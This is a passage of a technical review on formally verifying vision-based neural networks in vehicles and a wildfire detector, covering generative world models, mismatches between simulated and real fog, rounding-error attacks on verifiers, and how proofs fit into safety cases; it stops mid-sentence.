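Sydney Katz and colleagues built an early example in 2022 for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, as described in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). Software shrinks pictures from a camera on the wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A perception network uses them to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple rule turns both into a steering angle. Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network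 (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that tells real pictures from generated ones. The training pictures came from the flight simulator X-Plane. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 for everything else that can vary.

The generator had 2.76 million parameters, so the team trained a 232,000-parameter network to copy it. They then divided the possible starting states, up to 10 m from the centreline and 10° off course, into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier can compute bounds on the steering angle that hold for all its states and all latent values. One can use these bounds to calculate where the aircraft could be at the next step, then repeat the process to check whether it can leave the runway.

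The latent numbers are a weakness of this approach. They have no units, so a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 doesn't tell an engineer which lighting it covers. Akinwande and colleagues address this with what they call a stochastic world model, a generator whose latent numbers are physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. The vehicle's state determines the shapes in the picture. The physical quantities act only near the end of the network, where they scale and shift whole layers of the picture:

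h' = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

Here h is a value inside the network, z holds the physical quantities, and γ and β are linear in z. Because the formula multiplies two unknowns, γ and h, the verifier bounds their product above and below with planes. If γ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and h between 0 and 1, then at γ = 0.1 and h = 0.5 the product is 0.05, and the bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.1. Standard verifiers already handle all the other types of layer in the network.

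These models are very small. The one for a car's colour camera has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN it replaces, and it reproduced unseen simulator frames more closely than the GAN did.

The test case for proofs was emergency braking. A network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The possible states are divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. The property to prove for a cell is that the car stops in time from every state in it, for every picture the generator can produce. Cai, Fan and Bak had previously verified part of the system with a GAN that produces greyscale pictures.

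| Generator | Verified by | Cells proved | Cells with a collision | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey pictures | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey pictures | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour pictures | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The complete result for grey pictures uses the old GAN, so it comes from a better proof procedure, not from the world model. The procedure first simulates many random starts in each cell to find collisions, then calculates forwards which states the car can reach. For cells still undecided, it works backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to one. This backward step settled 3,774 of the 6,536 proved cells.

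For colour pictures, the program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. The world model made verification on colour pictures feasible, since the query with the original colour GAN didn't fit into the memory of an H100, a large data-centre graphics processor. But Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. Its average error on distance is 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for an attention network of the original size. Ten GPU-hours were enough to prove 10 cells with that larger network and 120 with the convolutional one.

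A cell can contain a collision that no network could prevent. In this model full braking slows the car by 7.9 m/s², so a car at 20 m/s needs about 25 m to stop. The proofs also let the physical quantities change at every step, which makes them stricter than reality. A proved cell is therefore safe even if the light flickers 20 times a second, but a collision might depend on flicker that no road would produce.

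### The wildfire detector and its blur

In the wildfire study *veriFIRE*, the effect has an exact description, but in a form that verifiers can't process. One network scans the infrared camera's frames for suspicious spots. A second network examines a 25-by-25-pixel crop of each spot from the current frame and the previous one, then outputs a confidence score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which the engineers set from recordings without fires to keep false alarms rare.

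The system has to detect fires early and from far away, when they are smaller than one pixel. A fire's appearance at that size depends almost entirely on how the sensor's optics spread a point of light. The manufacturer's blur function comes from simulation. It takes the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel and the spread σ, and returns the light falling on each pixel in a 5 by 5 grid around the fire. Multiplying the result by the fire's intensity adds the fourth parameter.

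The team replaced the function with a neural network trained on its outputs. The network takes the function's four parameters, passes them through layers of 64, 128 and 64 units, and returns the 25 pixel values. It has 18,521 trainable parameters. Its error was below the sensor's noise on both the training data and separate validation data. A fixed layer then adds the 25 values to the middle of a background picture and passes the result to the detector. The detector has 92,481 trainable parameters, less than a hundredth as many as ResNet18.

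The verifier has to prove that the score stays at or above the alarm threshold for every position within the pixel, every σ that manufacturing can produce, and every intensity in the operating range. The team keeps the ranges of σ and intensity confidential. The table compares the results with those for the simpler query on intensity alone.

| | Intensity only | Position, spread and intensity |
|---|---|---|
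| Inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Queries | 2,011 | 2,011 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56.4%) | 548 (27.3%) |
| Counterexamples | 877 (43.6%) | 212 (10.5%) |
| Out of time | 0 | 1,251 (62.2%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 44 s |
| Hardware per query | One processor | One graphics processor |

The team gives two figures for the number of blur queries, 1,698 in the description of the experiment and 2,011 in the results. The outcomes add up to 2,011, so that figure is probably correct.

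The reported average of 2,188 seconds per blur query is misleading because it counts every query that timed out as zero seconds. If each of those ran for the full four hours allowed, the average is about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours, and the whole experiment used more than 6,000 GPU hours.

A counterexample to the blur property is more serious than one to the intensity property, because it describes a fire that falls below the alarm threshold and that the system would miss. The team had used conventional random testing to choose a minimum intensity that the detector handles satisfactorily, but the verifier still found a miss on at least one background in ten. It found these misses quickly, which suggests that most of the 1,251 open cases could be proved with more time, though they could still include a rare failure.

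The intensity query is also weaker than monotonicity, despite its name. It only compares each intensity with the starting one, so the score could rise steeply and then fall most of the way back without violating the property. The blur query checks whether the score stays above the alarm threshold. Checking the same thing as the fire grows would be just as easy to encode and closer to what a fire service needs.

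Since the blur network only imitates the manufacturer's function, an engineer should check each counterexample by putting its four numbers into the original function and running the detector on the result. A proof can't be checked this way, and the team lists verifying the blur network as future work. A method like DeepG's might make the imitation unnecessary by enclosing each of the 25 pixel values between linear functions of the four parameters, with a correction for the error between samples. This would require the manufacturer to state how fast its function can change.

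## What the proof assumes about the world, the image and the computation

The wildfire proofs rely on a network that imitates a sensor. Haze proofs also rely on substitutes, such as a formula in place of real fog and exact arithmetic in place of a chip's rounded arithmetic. If a substitute differs too much from what it replaces, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to the vehicle.

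### Simulated weather and real weather

If the haze formula is inaccurate, the verifier checks pictures that the camera will never take and skips some that it will. One test is to run the same networks on simulated and real bad weather, as Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used about 26 segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. They scored each network on Cityscapes pictures with simulated effects, at the middle of five strengths, and on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

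The table gives the correlation between the two scores across the networks. A value of 1 means the simulated score predicts the real one perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

| Simulated effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 effects | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

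Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated effects are a reliable proxy overall, but the fog result matters more for a haze proof. Networks' scores in simulated and real fog have a correlation of only 0.349, so the simulated scores explain about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. With so few networks, a correlation that low isn't clearly different from zero. Simulated frost, which lays a semi-transparent photograph of frost over the picture, predicted performance in real fog much better.

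Even the strong result for snow is of limited use in a safety claim. If every network scored 20 points lower in real snow than in simulated snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulated scores would still be 20 points too high. The study also used only one strength for each effect, so it can't show whether thicker or thinner simulated fog would have matched better.

The evidence for blur is more encouraging. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tested classifiers on real blurry photographs and found that every training method that helped against simulated corruptions also helped against real blur.

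Fog is probably harder to imitate because it depends on distance. Agnihotri and colleagues' simulated fog does not account for distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, starts from the scattering law but replaces measured distances with a fixed pattern that makes the fog thickest towards the centre of the picture. The scene and labels stay identical at all ten fog levels, which is very hard to achieve with real photographs. But a drone near the edge of the frame gets less fog than one at the same distance in the centre.

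Mohamed and Huang simulated fog using estimated distances and asked people to compare it with an older simulation. People chose the new fog as more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. The comparisons don't show how close either simulation is to real fog, and Mohamed and Huang note that there is no widely accepted numerical measure of fog realism.

### Pixel values are not amounts of light

The haze formula also assumes that pixel values are proportional to the amount of light. The scattering law adds up amounts of light, but most cameras store roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2, so blending stored values gives a different result from blending light.

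Suppose a sign has black digits stored as 0.1 on a white face stored as 0.9, in fog with a stored colour of 0.8 and a severity of 0.45. The haze formula gives 0.415 for the digits and 0.855 for the face, a difference of 0.44. If we convert the stored values to light intensities, blend them and convert back, we get about 0.56 and 0.86, a difference of about 0.30. The haze formula gives that smaller difference at a severity of about 0.63.

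For a sign 20 m away, a severity of 0.45 should correspond to a visibility of 100 m. A proof up to 0.45 doesn't cover that fog if the classifier receives ordinary stored pictures, because their values aren't proportional to light. An engineer can either give the classifier values that are proportional to light or include the camera's response curve in the query. The second option adds a nonlinear function for every pixel value, much like the sigmoids at the end of an image generator.

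### Measuring the mismatch

The most direct way to check a perturbation model is to photograph the same object with and without the effect. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) did this for light and camera settings, using a camera in a controlled studio to take 202,000 photographs based on 2,000 pictures from TinyImageNet. It found that existing digital alterations didn't reproduce the resulting changes.

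For haze, an engineer could fix a camera at a known distance from a sign and photograph it on clear and foggy mornings, next to a visibility meter. For each foggy photograph, the engineer would find the severity that makes the formula fit best, then check two things:

- whether that severity agrees with the one calculated from the visibility and the distance
- how large the biggest remaining pixel difference is

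If the severities disagree, the conversion from visibility is wrong. If the pixel differences are large, the formula leaves out an effect, such as uneven fog.

### Effects that occur together

A proof for haze doesn't cover haze combined with low sun or a partly hidden sign. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five object detectors on stop signs in a driving simulator. Poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, reduced performance most. Performance also dropped when they combined bad weather with obstructions, with greater effects at longer distances. They checked these findings only qualitatively against recordings from a real test vehicle.

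In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) found that 954 of the 1,470 entries in CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards for computer vision, were relevant to changes in a single picture. No team will write a perturbation model for each of these, so a safety argument has to explain why the chosen effects and combinations are the ones that matter.

Simple image changes can also be a poor substitute for weather in training. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained classifiers on 14 kinds of traffic sign. In the heaviest of five levels of rain, a classifier with no special training was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 29.7% for one trained with AugMix, a popular mixture of hand-written image changes. Training with a learned model of rain gave 62.8%, or 70.2% when the training rain was milder. This comparison favours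 the learned model because it had learned the kind of rain used in the test.

### When a network imitates the effect

The wildfire team's blur network approximates the sensor manufacturer's function with an error below the sensor's noise. *veriFIRE* reports that laboratory measurements confirmed the function itself, also with an error negligible compared to the noise.

This is good evidence for typical settings, but a proof has to hold for every setting. If the team had checked 3,000 random settings and found no error above the noise, the 3/n rule would let them say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of settings have a larger error. The detector could miss a fire at one of those settings, and the proof would not show it.

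Comparing the error with the noise is also not enough when the detector's score is close to the alarm threshold. If a proof shows that the score never falls below the threshold but comes very close to it, a tiny error in the blur could turn an alarm into a miss.

A better approach is to put the error into the query. Suppose we can show that the network B differs from the true blur function by at most η in each of the 25 pixel values, at every setting s. The query then becomes

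for every setting s and every e with each |eᵢ| ≤ η: f + e) ≥ threshold

The true blur is always one of the patterns B(s) + e, so a proof covers the manufacturer's function as well as the imitation. This requires a small pixel box with 25 extra inputs. In the two-pixel haze example with margin 0.45 − 0.6ε, an error of up to 0.01 in each pixel lowers the worst margin by 0.02, which reduces the provable severity from 0.75 to about 0.717.

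To find η, an engineer can run both functions on a grid of settings, record the largest difference, and correct for the gaps between grid points as DeepG does for rotated pictures. If the largest recorded difference is 0.004, the difference changes by at most 0.2 per unit of the setting, and the grid points are 0.01 apart, then η = 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.005. With several settings, each needs its own correction.

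Haze proofs also need a small pixel box to account for rounding. The haze layer produces exact values, but a stored image has only 256 levels, so each stored value can differ from the exact one by up to 1/510, or about 0.002. Without a box of that radius, the proof covers only the exact hazy images, not the rounded ones. Adding the box gives the query one more input for every pixel value, which makes verification harder.

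### Generators that learned from pictures

When a generator has learned an effect from pairs of pictures, we have no exact function to compare it with, so we can only test it on pairs kept out of training. For each altered picture, we search for the latent values that reproduce it best and record the largest remaining pixel difference. If that difference is 0.05, the pixel box needs a radius of 0.05, which is larger than any radius in common use.

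The result also depends on where the pairs came from. With Wu and colleagues' simulated fog, a low error on held-out pairs would show only that the generator had learned the simulation.

Generated pictures can differ from photographs even before any weather is added. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to generate pictures of ImageNet classes with 14 kinds of change, including weather, each on a continuous scale. On generated pictures without these changes, a standard ResNet-50 classifier was right 68% of the time, rising to 74% after the team adjusted the generator to imitate ImageNet more closely. Some of a classifier's errors on generated snow may therefore come from the generator rather than the snow.

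### Choosing the bound from operating conditions

The bound must be large enough to cover the weather that the vehicle will encounter, but small enough that objects in the image are still visible. At ε = 1, for instance, haze leaves a blank picture.

The definition of visibility gives an upper limit for the severity bound. An object at the limit of visibility keeps 5% of its contrast, so its severity is 0.95. A larger bound would require the classifier to recognise objects beyond the official visibility. A sensible bound for speed signs is lower, because reading digits takes more contrast than noticing a dark shape.

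The vehicle's stopping distance gives a more useful figure. Vassilev and colleagues calculate it in metres as

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48 km/h (30 mph) with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). In 100 m visibility, a stop sign at those distances has a severity of 0.54 or 0.78. Since fog often comes with wet roads, 0.78 is the safer bound.

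If the verifier can prove the classifier only up to 0.54, the car can slow down to about 32 km/h. Its stopping distance on the wet road is then 26 m again, so a proof up to 0.54 is enough.

In the wildfire study, the team took the maximum fire intensity from the sensor's limits but chose the minimum by testing the detector, so the minimum partly depends on how well the detector works. A fire service would want a minimum based on the size and distance of the fires it needs to catch, and a weaker detector shouldn't get an easier requirement.

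### Choosing the bound from what people can recognise

Another option is to require the classifier to cope with any change that doesn't affect people's ability to recognize what a picture shows. Hu and colleagues measured how changes affect people using about 2,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. They tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 altered pictures for each and five people per picture.

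They measured each change by how much it degraded the picture, because the same setting can ruin one photograph and improve another. Brightening a dark photograph, for example, may make a car easier to see. This measure, called visual change, is 1 minus a standard score for how much visual information survives. It runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (everything lost). They grouped the pictures by visual change and looked for the level at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original pictures.

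| Change | Limit on ImageNet photographs | Limit on CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |

CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and already look blurry, so people tolerate less additional damage. The limits were stable when the team recalculated them from random subsets of the ImageNet results, but the table shows that limits from one dataset don't apply to another. Anyone working with 32 by 32 pixel road signs would need to run their own experiment.

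An engineer can turn such a limit into a perturbation bound by calculating a photograph's visual change at many severities. The bound p is the severity at which the visual change reaches the limit, for example 0.77 for contrast. Each photograph gets its own p, which suits DeepCert's contrast formula because the formula's effect depends heavily on the exposure.

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 classifiers, and none met the requirement with 95% confidence. On ImageNet, their accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point within the human limits. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop was 8 points, for one classifier under contrast changes. These are averages from random tests. A verifier searches for the worst severity for each picture, so a proof up to the same limits would be much more demanding.

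The limits have weaknesses as requirements:

- A driver usually looks at a sign for longer than 200 milliseconds and may recognise it through thicker fog than the participants could.
- A smaller experiment is less likely to detect a drop in accuracy, so it tends to produce a more generous limit.
- People's average accuracy may hold up even though some individual pictures are already unreadable, so someone should look at counterexamples near the limit.
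- The experiment didn't include haze, and the measure of visual change doesn't apply to rotation or camera movement.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 classes of object in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. People's accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then quickly, and that point is a natural place to set p. The curves for five kinds of blur were so similar that all five could share one limit.

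No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, three networks were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. Human ability is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement.

A learned generator may change the object itself as the severity increases. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter to remove generated pictures that no longer showed the right class. It caught 88% of them and wrongly removed 12% of the good pictures. A simpler filter caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%. It also removed more of the hard pictures, which made the classifier look more robust than it was. A verifier has no such filter and covers every picture in the latent range, including those that no longer show the object.

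### The photograph and its label

Each proof starts from one labelled photograph. If the label is wrong and the classifier agrees with it, the verifier can prove that the classifier gives the wrong answer at every severity. There are usually few enough photographs behind the proofs for a second person to check their labels. Hu and colleagues also define a requirement that needs no labels, which is that the answer should stay the same after the change. A proof of this shows that the classifier is consistent, but its answer may still be wrong.

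The wildfire team knows the correct labels because it adds simulated fires to real recordings that contain none. Its queries assume that the earlier of the two frames shows no fire. If a fire is already faintly visible in that frame, a separate algorithm that the proofs don't cover corrects for it.

A photograph may already contain some haze. In 1 km visibility, a sign 20 m away has a haze severity of 0.06. If the formula adds haze of severity up to 0.45, the proof covers total severities from 0.06 to 0.48, but not the same sign in perfectly clear air. One solution is to start the range of ε slightly below zero, at −0.06/(1 − 0.06) ≈ −0.064, where the formula removes the existing haze.

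Some differences between objects aren't matters of severity. *OOD-CV* (2021), a collection of real photographs sorted by what is unusual about them, points out that simulated changes can't imitate an unfamiliar shape or pose. A bent sign, or one with an older design, therefore needs a separate photograph and proof.

Brückner and Lomuscio proved ResNet18 robust to mild blur for 46 of 50 pictures, or 92%. With so few pictures, the share of similar pictures for which a proof would succeed could be from about 81% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval). Even this range assumes that the 50 pictures are a random sample of what the camera will see.

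Test pictures should also be separate from the training data. The drone study kept each clear video and all its foggy versions together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the network could have trained on nearly the same frames it was tested on.

### The network that runs on the chip

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A chip rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

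Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that make it give wrong answers when rounding goes a certain way. One such network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, using the same software on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten together.

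They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the altered networks. A verifier passed if it never reported a picture as robust.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit numbers | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

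Szász and colleagues tried the hardest version in eight environments, and it never gave wrong answers in any of them. They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

This attack works only if someone can tamper with the weights. An ordinary network is unlikely to have weights near 16 million next to weights near 1, so rounding usually matters only when the margin is close to zero. The risk is greater for a team that downloads its network from an unknown source.

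For an ordinary network, a textbook limit on rounding error holds for any order of additions. Adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic gives an error of at most about (n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, or about 0.002 for 3,072 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10. An engineer can carry these errors through the layers and require the margin to stay above the total error instead of above zero. The total error may become too large to be useful in a deep network, and the limit doesn't apply if the software calculates the sums with a different formula.

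Szász and colleagues describe a stricter option for chips that always add in the same known order, where the verifier can calculate its bounds in that order and with the same rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. It stores numbers as scaled whole numbers, so the order of additions doesn't change the result as long as no sum exceeds the available range.

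For uniform white haze, an engineer can instead run the classifier on every stored picture that the haze can produce from a given photograph, using the chip, software and settings that the vehicle will use on the road. The results then include all the rounding. This proves robustness for that photograph as long as the chip always gives the same answer for the same picture.

### Checking the verifier

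The verifier may also be wrong, as the errors in the yearly contest show. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found bugs in an earlier program by Leino and colleagues that certifies robustness. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which barely changes the network's sensitivity. The program then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were correctly classified and robust, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

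Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that programs meet their specifications. The replacement calculates a limit L on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the picture changes. It certifies a picture if the gap is larger than L times the radius of the allowed change. It uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors, although they say some other floating-point issues remain.

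This certifier covers every change within a given straight-line distance of the original picture, so it has the same drawback for haze as the pixel box. The test above used a radius of 1.58, and white haze moves a typical handwritten digit that far at a severity of only about 0.06.

Large verification libraries are too complex to check in this way. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the mathematical rules that the libraries use. One such rule places a straight line above a ReLU whose input runs from l to u. The paper's tool, ProveSound, uses a solver to look for values of l, u and the input that put the ReLU above that line. If none exist, the rule is safe for networks of any design. The tool doesn't check whether the library's code applies the rule correctly.

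A third approach, which the contest's organisers hope to require, is for the verifier to output a proof with each answer and for a small independent program to check it. In the small example network from the section on verifiers, both ReLUs are on for severities from 0.3 to 0.5, so the margin is v − 0.40. A counterexample would need v ≤ 0.40, but v is at least 0.44 in this range. The proof for this case consists of these two inequalities, and the checker only has to confirm that they contradict each other. A full proof contains such a contradiction for every case that the verifier considered.

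*veriFIRE* cites a 2022 paper by Isac and colleagues on producing such proofs for neural networks. The program that checks these proofs can be short enough for a person to read in full, so bugs in the much larger verifier matter less. But the proof still applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so the engineer also needs to allow for rounding errors.

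## What the results are worth in a safety case

Running a verifier on a set of sign photographs gives an engineer a list of proofs, counterexamples and timeouts. The people who decide whether a car may drive in fog need to know how often it will misread a sign on a real road. A safety case has to connect the verifier's results to that misreading rate, and the proofs supply only part of the connection.

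### Claims, argument, context and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the main parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim. Every claim has a context, the conditions under which it is meant to hold.

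Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of standard boxes and arrows. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts from "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" and splits this into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own boxes, so a reviewer can challenge each separately. Some regulators require a safety case, for example in UK nuclear energy (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*).

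### One branch for a speed-sign classifier

Suppose a car has to read speed-limit signs by the time they are 20 m away, in fog with a visibility of 100 m or more. The scattering law turns this into a largest severity of 0.45. The branch of the safety case could look like this:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | In fog, the classifier misreads at most 0.3% of the speed-limit signs that the car passes | Claims 1.1 to 1.5 |
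| Context | Daytime, uniform fog, visibility of at least 100 m, signs at most 20 m away, a named camera, pixel values proportional to light | Description of the operational design domain |
| Argument | Such fog has a severity of at most 0.45. If a random sample of signs withstands every severity up to 0.45, few signs on the road can fail | The sampling formula |
| Claim 1.1 | Each of 1,000 photographs keeps its correct class at every severity from 0 to 0.45 | Results from two different verifiers |
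| Claim 1.2 | The haze formula matches real fog closely enough | Clear and foggy photographs of the same signs, taken next to a visibility meter |
| Claim 1.3 | The photographs are a random sample of the signs the car will pass, with correct labels | Record of how the team chose them, and a second check of the labels |
| Claim 1.4 | The network on the car's chip gives the same answers as the network in the proof | Tests on the chip and an allowance for rounding |
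| Claim 1.5 | The car notices when visibility drops below 100 m and stops relying on the classifier | Tests of the visibility sensor and of the car's response |

The verifier supports only claim 1.1. The other four subclaims need evidence from photographs, measurements and tests on the vehicle, and claim 1 is unsupported if any of them is false.

A different context needs a different bound. For instance, the bound is about 0.63 for the stored pictures in the earlier example, whose values aren't proportional to light, and 0.70 for signs 40 m away.

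### Where proofs enter the AMLAS method

The best-known method for building such a case for a learned component is AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version at the University of York. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it must meet.
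2. Turn those into requirements that a team can test on a learned model.
3. Collect data and show that they are suitable.
4. Train the model and record the decisions.
5. Verify the model on data that the training team has not seen.
6. Deploy the model and check it in the complete system.

Each stage has a template argument for the team to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

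Proofs enter the safety case at stage 5. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a stop-sign detector. Its template places test results and formal proofs side by side under the claim that the model meets a requirement. Besides providing the verifier's output, the team must justify that the proved property captures what the requirement intends, and must show that the formal model adequately represents both the network and its operating environment. Claims 1.2 and 1.4 in the branch above correspond to that last point.

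In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the camera frames in which one is within 80 m. Stage 2 combines this with limits on false detections and position errors into a single requirement that the detector's mean average precision be at least 0.90. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. The detector must also score at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and other conditions. For fog, Paterson and colleagues suggest using DeepCert to find the severity at which the score falls below 0.90. In their illustrative plot this severity is 0.5, and they say the detector meets the robustness requirement if the fog in normal operation stays below it.

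For a sign 80 m away, a severity of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 m. When visibility is 100 m, the severity at that distance is 0.91 and the sign is almost invisible. The example lists the fog levels only as none, low, medium and high, so a reader can't tell which of these visibilities the detector withstands. A team following this example should replace the four words with visibilities in metres.

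The score is also an average, so it can stay above 0.90 while the detector misses some signs in fog much thinner than 0.5. A proof for each photograph would show which signs those are, but Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods don't yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. DeepCert's proofs covered only small classifiers, so most of the evidence for a detector like this one would come from tests.

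The proofs from stage 5 may no longer apply after stage 6. In the example, the car's hardware needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights with fewer digits. This changes the network, so Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification activities on the deployment hardware. Yan and colleagues describe the same problem in robot control software, where evidence goes out of date when the system changes and nobody repeats the verification. Their tools generate the formal properties from structured requirements, run the verification and insert the results into the safety case. A team that regularly retrains its sign classifier would benefit from similar tools.

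### From photographs to the signs on the road

A proof covers one photograph, so any claim about new signs relies on sampling. If 1,000 randomly chosen signs each have a proof, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of signs fail. To show that at most one sign in a million fails, the team would need proofs for about three million signs. At ten seconds per proof, one machine would finish in less than a year. Collecting three million clear photographs of different signs and labelling them all correctly would be much harder.

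The vehicle's safety target determines how many signs are enough. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from the number of stop signs that a careful and competent driver misses per 1,000 miles, then dividing by the number of signs on such a route. If one miss per 1,000 miles is acceptable and the car passes 500 signs in that distance, the classifier may fail on 0.2% of them. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 1,500 proofs without a failure.

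Proofs give a stronger result than the same number of tests. If the team tests each of 1,000 signs in one randomly chosen fog and the classifier is always right, it misreads at most about 0.3% of the signs it meets in fog, provided that fog on the road follows the same distribution. If the team instead proves that the classifier reads all 1,000 signs correctly at every severity up to a bound, at most about 0.3% of signs can be misread at any severity in that range. The misreading rate is then at most about 0.3% however fog severity is distributed within the range, and it may be far lower if most failures occur in a narrow band of severities. Proofs don't reduce the number of signs needed.

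The photographs must be a random sample, which conflicts with another goal of stage 5. Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of photographs that fail in such a collection can't be used as an estimate for the road. A team needs a separate random sample, or must weight the difficult cases by how often they occur.

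### What counterexamples and timeouts contribute

In most sets of queries, some won't end in a proof. Suppose the verifier proves 960 of 1,000 signs, finds counterexamples for 30 and runs out of time on 10. The 95% upper limit on the share of signs that fail is then about 4% if the ten undecided signs are all robust and about 5% if they all fail. A safety case should use 5%. Leaving the ten signs out of the sample would be wrong, because undecided signs tend to be borderline cases and are more likely than others to fail.

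A counterexample disproves the claim for that photograph, but it also gives a severity that an engineer can convert into a visibility. Running the classifier at several hundred nearby severities shows how wide the range of failures is. If the 30 signs that can fail, 3% of the sample, do so on average in 2% of the fog the car meets, they cause misreadings in only 0.06% of encounters in fog.

The team could respond to counterexamples by retraining the network or by lowering the bound, for instance by restricting the car to visibilities above 200 m. Either way, it needs new photographs for the sampling argument. If it picks the bound at which all 1,000 signs pass, it has used those signs to choose the claim and can't also use them as an independent test of it.

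### Weighting by how the car is used

Fog is rare in most places, so a failure in fog matters less to the overall risk than an equally common failure in clear air. An operational profile states how likely each kind of input is when the system is in use. Dong and colleagues use it to define the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. They split the possible inputs into small cells and add up

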